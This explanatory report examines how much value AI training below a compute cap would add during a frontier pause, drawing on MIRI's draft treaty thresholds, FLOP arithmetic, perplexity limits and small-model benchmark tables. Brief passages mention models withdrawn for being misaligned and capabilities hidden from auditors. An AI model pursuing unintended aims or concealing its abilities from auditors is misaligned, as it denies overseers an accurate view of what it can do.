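# The value of AI training that continues below a compute cap during a pause on frontier training

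## What does sub-cap training add if existing AI models stay in use?

A frontier pause is a halt to training general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that would be more capable than any that already exist. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Many pause proposals would set a compute cap, which bans training runs that use more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums and multiplications that a chip performs. Smaller runs, called sub-cap training, would remain legal. People could also keep using existing models. The best of these would form a frozen frontier, because larger runs to surpass them would be banned.

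One detailed example is an agreement between the United States and China proposed in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the two countries would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the largest runs now use. They would monitor the larger runs below that limit and allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

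A list of everything that small models can do would overstate the value of training below the cap, because existing models can already do many of the same things.

### The pause debate in 2026

By early December 2026 no government had put a compute cap into force, but the idea of slowing down had spread from advocacy groups to the AI companies. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development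 within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

The calls grew more specific on 30 November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory audits, government power to block training runs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrast these statements with the record since September, which consists of a voluntary accord at the White House, with no new laws and no real enforcement.

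Few of these leaders want a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

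The dispute also covers small models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules, but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" inside businesses. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models because people can download and alter them. A compute cap would in principle spare the models that Sacks has in mind. Whether it should spare them depends partly on how much good they do.

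### How a training run uses compute

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run adjusts them. The run starts with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous body of data, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor and regards most other modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

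Researchers estimate training compute with a formula that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives as C ≈ 6NT. C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and T is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as a hospital's radiology images. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and rewards the good attempts. It uses more compute per token than pre-training because the model must generate each attempt before learning from it, and a second copy of the model often scores the text for reference. Assuming the usual two FLOP per parameter to read or write a token, reinforcement learning with a second copy takes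 about ten FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with six for pre-training.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can require very few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions work that used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses each time someone runs it. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more inference compute and often answers better. A cap on training does not limit inference compute.

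A few years ago a regulator could have ignored everything after pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that fine-tuning used so little compute by comparison that including it would hardly change the total. That is much less safe now. OpenAI's own measurements show little difference in pre-training quality between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. (Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.)

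How much developers could adapt existing models therefore depends on how the cap counts post-training. A recital of the European Union's AI Act suggests adding up all the compute used to train a model, including fine-tuning. Under a cap that followed this rule, even brief fine-tuning of a frontier model would be illegal, because the total would include the original training run. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which would allow modest adaptation of existing models.

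### Scaling laws and effective compute

Compute caps rely on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) traces these laws to work from 2020 and a 2022 refinement that showed how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Returns diminish along the curve. For illustration, if each tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the avoidable error, a thousandfold increase would reduce that error from 100 to 90, then 81, then about 73.

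A cap could deprive users of useful abilities even if it only removes the flat end of the curve, where more compute barely reduces prediction error. Prediction error is a poor guide to what people can do with a model, because particular abilities can appear abruptly while average error falls slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers cannot reliably predict when this will happen.

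Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and better data, also moves the curve, so a later run can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. The same report cites an estimate of two to six times fewer each year. Researchers account for both compute and algorithmic progress with effective compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁵. Under a cap on training FLOP, effective compute can still grow through gains in efficiency.

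Pachocki's alternative is for developers to agree on limits to prediction error itself, which would bind however efficient the methods became. These limits would still not cover post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones that anyone can download and modify) from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to the prediction error of the underlying pre-trained model and the release date. With prediction error held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open-weight models. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over to the closed labs under an actual limit. The developers of those 19 models also benefited from an advancing frontier, which they would not have during a pause.

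### The comparison

The value of sub-cap training is the difference between two worlds:

*value of sub-cap training = (benefits with frozen frontier models and sub-cap training) − (benefits with frozen frontier models alone)*

In the second world nobody trains anything. The simplest form of pause described in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would come close to this. It requires companies to spend all of their compute on serving existing models to outside customers, and to leave idle any compute they cannot use that way.

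Even without sub-cap training, existing models become more useful and more widely used during a pause. Engineers find cheaper ways to run them. Chips that were used to train new models become available for inference, so models can reason for longer. Programmers write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Adoption also takes years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants took one to four years to spread among software developers, and medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need another three to five years to reach wide use. Sub-cap training may therefore have contributed nothing to a hospital's first adoption of an AI model in the third year of a pause.

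Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, describes a similar thought experiment and remarks on the lack of good analysis. In Guthmann's version, the frontier models' parameters become public, companies keep improving their software and workflows, and each team may fine-tune each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute. Because fine-tuning is training, its gains count toward what sub-cap training adds, not toward the value of keeping existing models in use.

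If a law firm wants contracts summarised and a frozen frontier model already does this well, a new small model that does it equally well adds only the cost saving and whatever the firm gains by keeping documents on its own machines. If the frontier model does it badly and the small one does it well, the whole improvement counts as value added by sub-cap training.

The result depends on which existing models stay in use. VandeHei and Allen relay reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If those models were withheld, the best existing models available to the public would be the weaker, released generation, which small models could surpass more easily.

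Withdrawing existing models would change the answer far more. This could happen, since the AI Futures Project wants companies to be ready to withdraw a model if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nearly everything sub-cap models do would then count as added value, because the user's alternative would be an older model or none. The sub-cap models would probably also be worse, because a withdrawn model could not serve as a teacher for distillation, and nobody could fine-tune a closed model after its owner had shut it off. Copies of open-weight models would survive and become the new baseline.

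A frontier that slows without stopping has the opposite effect. Lifland projects that Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has already delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates come from a speculative model and have wide error bars, but the implication for small models does not depend on the exact numbers. A specialised model keeps its edge only until the next general release overtakes it, and a small model can hardly pass the frontier while the frontier is moving. However, each new release gives small developers a better teacher model.

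### Four ways to add value

Sub-cap training can add to what existing frontier models offer in four ways. It can provide the same abilities more cheaply or privately, produce specialised models, handle kinds of data that general models handle badly, and eventually produce models that surpass the existing ones overall.

Lower cost is the easiest of these benefits to deliver. A developer can distil a frontier model into a small one, or train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal for its size under the scaling laws. The second method uses extra compute once, during training, but saves compute on every later use. A clinic or a bank can also run a small model on hardware it controls, which keeps its data private. These gains are limited, because the user could get the same answer from the frozen model at a higher price, and a well-funded user could also run that model privately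 if it has open weights.

Much of what Sacks calls the long tail is specialisation. A company fine-tunes an existing model on its own records or its own programming language until it outperforms a general model on that work. The right comparison is with a frozen frontier model that has access to the same records and plenty of inference compute, which is harder to beat than the same model without them.

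A chat model is not a substitute for a model trained directly on molecules or genomes, even though its training data includes a great deal about biology. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of biomolecules, and Evo 2 models genomes. If frontier chat models were the only alternative, most of a new scientific model's benefit would count as added by sub-cap training. But existing scientific models would also stay in use during a pause, so a successor to AlphaFold 3 would add only what it does better than AlphaFold 3.

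Passing the frozen frontier is the only one of the four that would raise the general level of ability available to everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot do this directly, since it depends on a stronger model that already exists. Passing the frontier would take enough algorithmic progress to raise the effective compute of a permitted run above that of the runs that produced the frozen models. Success would also undo the pause by creating the more capable models the cap was meant to prevent. To guard against this, MIRI's draft restricts research into methods that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and it gives a technical body the power to revise the thresholds.

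## Where would the cap sit, and how large a model fits under it?

Published proposals put the cap anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer could train a conventional model of about 90 billion parameters at the low end and nearly 3 trillion at the high end. A cap at the high end would also have allowed the largest training runs of 2025. The level of the cap matters a great deal, but so do the rules on fine-tuning, inspections and exemptions, which get less attention.

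### MIRI's thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text of the MIRI draft. Under this draft, nobody needs permission to train a model below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance to an international technical body and give its staff access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt it if the model shows worrying abilities. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.

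The inspections could discourage a lot of legal training. A hospital group that trained a model on patient records with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to those records. The draft forbids unauthorised copying, but some organisations would still prefer to stay below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the headline cap.

People are allowed to keep using existing models, but any further training of them counts as post-training, which has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them, but could prevent large modifications.

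A limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves ample room for ordinary fine-tuning. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has about 37 billion parameters active for each token, so training it takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the limit would allow training on about 450 billion tokens. A company that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the threshold for reporting.

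Reinforcement learning could exceed the limit on post-training. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, took about 4 × 10²⁴. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took more than the 10²³ FLOP allowed for a post-training run. A company could then adapt DeepSeek-V3 to its business but probably could not turn it into R1 in a single run. It might do so in several runs, because the articles on training limit each post-training run but have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

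The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore could not count an 8-bit operation as half on the grounds that chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. But the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude the compute a teacher model uses to write training data. If so, a developer could have a frozen frontier model write trillions of tokens for a student model without using any of the student's FLOP allowance.

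The draft would also let the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. An exempted run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, so for a large medical model the cap would work more like a licensing requirement than a ban. Exemptions could matter a great deal for scientific models if they need more compute than the cap allows.

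### Why 10²⁴?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind these numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate FLOP before a run starts, and inspectors can check the total by monitoring the chips.

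Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore chose a cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

The cap also takes into account expected improvements in training methods. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the agreement would match a run of between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1's training compute. MIRI added that recent data suggest a much faster trend, in which case the first models trained under the cap would be even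 more capable.

MIRI set the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. Both thresholds also fit the draft's rule on chips, which requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A secret run on an unregistered cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold easily, but reaching the upper one would be very slow. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is harder to enforce than the upper threshold, because an unregistered cluster could reach it in 73 days.

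MIRI does not insist on these exact numbers, and acknowledges that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". It contrasts its aim with that of someone worried about job losses, who might want a cap so low that nobody ever trained a better model than those that already exist. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models, so its cap could in principle allow models somewhat better than today's. It recommends staying below the current frontier only because it does not know how much better they could safely be. A government more confident about this could accept MIRI's argument and still choose a higher cap.

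### Higher caps and other treaties

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted a treaty around the same idea in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Their treaty would ban AI systems above a compute threshold agreed by the signatories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on enforcement. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines FLOP limits in tamper-proof hardware with licences and tracking of chips through the supply chain.

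In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a separate limit on how fast a model may run. He wants to stop the development of highly autonomous general intelligence while keeping powerful AI tools.

The largest training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimate. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been about twice that, so the leading companies could have kept training larger models until they reached the limit, and nearly all their training would have been below the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, permitted runs would at first produce models well behind those people can already use.

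### From FLOP to model size

The formula C ≈ 6NT converts a cap into a model size once a developer has decided how much data to use. DeepMind's 2022 work on scaling laws, often called Chinchilla after the model it produced, suggested about 20 training tokens per parameter as the most efficient ratio for a given training budget. Substituting T = 20N gives:

*C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(C / 120)*

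For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, N is about 91 billion parameters and T about 1.8 trillion tokens. Because N grows with the square root of C, raising the cap a hundredfold allows a model only ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data.

The table applies this to each power of ten. MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ run at about a million dollars, and the other costs scale that figure up or down. They cover only chip rental for one successful run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The chip counts assume a 90-day run and the same efficiency as MIRI's estimate for 16 H100s, which MIRI calls realistic but optimistic. The compute figures for the DeepSeek and OpenAI models come from MIRI, and the figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for GPT-Neo and Meta's Llama models apply the formula to the parameter and token counts their developers published.

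| Cap (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Training tokens | Rough cost | H100s for 90 days | A model that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 180 billion | $10,000 | 1 or 2 | GPT-Neo 2.7B (7 × 10²¹) |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 580 billion | $100,000 | 13 | Llama 2 7B (8 × 10²²) |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | $1 million | 130 | Llama 2 70B (8 × 10²³) |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | $10 million | 1,300 | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴); gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
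| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | $100 million | 13,000 | Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | $1 billion | 130,000 | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) |

A training run at MIRI's cap costs a million dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university department could afford. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, only a few companies and governments could afford a run that used all of it.

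### Smaller and sparser models

Few developers would train exactly the models in the second column, because the 20-to-1 ratio minimizes prediction error for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 91 billion parameters uses about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Processing 5.5 trillion tokens for users therefore takes about as much compute as training the model did.

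A developer could spend the same 10²⁴ FLOP training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. Its prediction error would be somewhat higher, but each token would take less than a tenth as much compute to generate, and the model would fit on a single chip. Meta has trained models of both kinds. Llama 2 70B (2023) was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B (2024) on about 15 trillion, so the smaller model used slightly less training compute. In Meta's own tests, the chat version of the smaller model beat that of the larger one on general knowledge, coding and mathematics. Some of that improvement came from better data and another year of research, so the benefit of longer training alone is smaller than this comparison suggests.

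The 8-billion-parameter model is especially attractive during a pause. A 91-billion-parameter model trained under MIRI's cap would compete with frozen frontier models that are better at nearly everything, so it would have little to offer except a lower price, and the 8-billion-parameter model would be cheaper still. The larger model makes more sense for a developer working with data that the frontier models handle badly, where quality matters more than the cost of each answer.

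A developer can also fit a larger model under the cap by using only part of it for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Only the selected experts count towards N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and activates 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with MIRI's figure. A conventional model of the same total size would have needed about 18 times as much compute for the same number of tokens.

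A model of DeepSeek-V3's full size could be trained under MIRI's cap, on about 4.5 trillion tokens instead of the original 14.8 trillion. A FLOP cap therefore does not set a maximum number of parameters. The main drawback of a sparse model like this one is that the hardware has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, even though each token uses only a fraction of them. Such models therefore suit a data centre better than a clinic running a model on its own machine.

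### A limit on prediction error

Pachocki's proposal would limit the result of pre-training instead of the compute that goes into it. The measure is perplexity, or more exactly its logarithm, which is the same as the prediction error (or "loss") that scaling laws describe. A developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

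*log-perplexity = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)*

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 50%. OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as models move from 0.70 to 0.68. The post does not specify where the first limit should be, but it asks developers to agree on one and stay behind it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) reports that several OpenAI employees quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

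There may be little time to settle the details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's range at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent one.

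A perplexity limit near the current frontier would permit much larger training runs than MIRI's cap. For example, training a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens, so that it would be cheap to run, would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's cap. But a model that small would probably predict text much worse than the frontier models and so fall well within the perplexity limit. A weather model of any size would also be legal, since forecasting weather doesn't require predicting code. A second company could even repeat an entire frontier pre-training run, provided that the resulting model did not cross the limit.

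The largest difference is in post-training. Replying to Pachocki for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

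If Ivanov's result for open-weight models also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The frontier would keep moving, so small models would have to compete with new, better-trained large ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still think the limit would be worth having as part of a larger set of rules.

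A perplexity limit is stricter than a FLOP cap in one respect, because it would still restrict researchers who found a way to reach frontier-level prediction with only 10²³ FLOP.

A limit on perplexity would also be harder to enforce. A developer can estimate perplexity from smaller experiments, but can measure it only after training the model. Comparing companies' scores also requires care, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 130. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.72. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves most of this problem,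 and the OpenAI employees said this adjustment would not be difficult.

Deliberate manipulation is a bigger problem. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable. It would still have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that letter zero probability. Auditors would notice a trick this crude, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

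### A budget for the whole company

Both kinds of limit apply to one model at a time. Under MIRI's compute threshold alone, a company could spend a billion dollars on a thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP and use them to discover better training methods. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the total compute that an AI company uses to make its models more capable. Small training runs would then count toward the same limit as large ones.

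The effect on small models would depend on which activities counted toward the cap. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress, but they disregard activities that use very little compute. They also exempt narrow product development, though they suggest regulators could drop this exemption if it made the rules too hard to apply. With the exemption, an AI company could continue to build specialised products without using up its compute budget. A new general-purpose model would count in full, even if it was far smaller than the company's existing models.

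## How capable are the general-purpose models that fit under a cap?

In early 2026 the best model likely to fit under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was about as capable overall as the leading models of mid-2025. Small models answer hard science questions and fix ordinary software bugs almost as well as much larger ones. They recall fewer facts, and many do worse on tasks with many steps. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed models closer to the frontier.

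### Models on either side of 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the training compute of many models and lists it beside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on this index. The best of the scored models with an estimate below 10²⁴ FLOP is Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024. It scores 131, slightly more than GPT-4o's 129. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in May 2026, scores 159.

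Phi-4 is old, and a much better model probably fits under the cap too. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Alibaba's hosted version scores 145, level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for this model, but it estimates that the predecessor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That figure follows from 3 billion active parameters and the 36 trillion training tokens that Tramel lists in *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. Pre-training the newer model would have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP only if Alibaba used more than about 55 trillion tokens.

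Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its own results into a separate Intelligence Index. The table shows Epoch AI's figures beside April 2026 index scores from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) and *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Intelligence Index |
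|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 5.5 × 10²³ | – | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Feb 2026 | probably under 10²⁴ | 145 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 131 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | 52 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | 42 (medium effort) |
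| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | unknown | 158 | 60 |

The two indexes give different impressions of how much capability a higher cap would add. Kimi K2.5 probably took about nine times as much compute to train as Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. It leads by only 3 points on the ECI, where Qwen's score is uncertain by several points, but by 10 on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which only just fits under 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 5 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on the Intelligence Index but 8 lower than GPT-5.5.

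Capabilities under much lower caps are harder to judge, because few developers now train general-purpose models with so little compute. The highest-scoring model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024. It scores 117, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A developer using 2026 methods could presumably do much better than Phi-3-mini with the same compute.

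Both small and frontier models have improved since the spring. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses a different scale, the Progress Index, on which the best small models scored just over 300 in November. The strongest model that might fit under 10²⁴ FLOP, K2 Horizon MoVA from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored 281. It has 4 billion active parameters, so it would fit if its developers trained it on fewer than about 42 trillion tokens. Also in November, OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra.

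### What runs on a gaming card

Many comparisons of small and large models start from the hardware a model needs. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI asked how far the best open-weight models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the frontier. Their example was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The small models they collected had 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. The largest fit in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory only when compressed. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

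The study used four measures. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. The third measure was an older, easier version of the Intelligence Index. The fourth, LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers and turns their preferences into a rating like those in chess. The table compares the best small model on each measure with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and with GPT-5.

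| Measure | Best small model by August 2025 | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 75 | 85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 84 | 87 |
| Intelligence Index | 53 (Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507) | 52 | 69 |
| LMArena | 1,382 (Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507) | 1,398 | 1,461 |

Both small models came out in July 2025, seven to eight months after o1. Across the whole data set, Somala and Emberson estimated the lag at 6 to 12 months, in line with an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. They warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

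Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, included no new edition by late October 2026, but later scores suggest that the lag has not grown. In April 2026 the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, eight months after GPT-5's release. In August its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), one point less than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters.

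The first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level was GPT-5.4, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GPT-5.4 came out in March, which puts Qwen3.8 27B about five months behind. The distance to the very best model was larger, since Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 in June. (GLM-5.2's own score rose from 51 to 53 between the two reports, so a difference of a point or two means little.)

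### Strengths and weaknesses

A small model's shortcomings are clearest in comparison with a larger model from the same developer and generation. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in several sizes, including a 27-billion-parameter model and a 397-billion-parameter model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported the coding scores below. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can fix problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering wrongly lowers a model's score more than declining to answer.

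| Test | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 76.2% | 73.4% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2% | 50.9% | 49.5% | 57.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 59.3% |
| AA-Omniscience | −42 | −30 | – | – |

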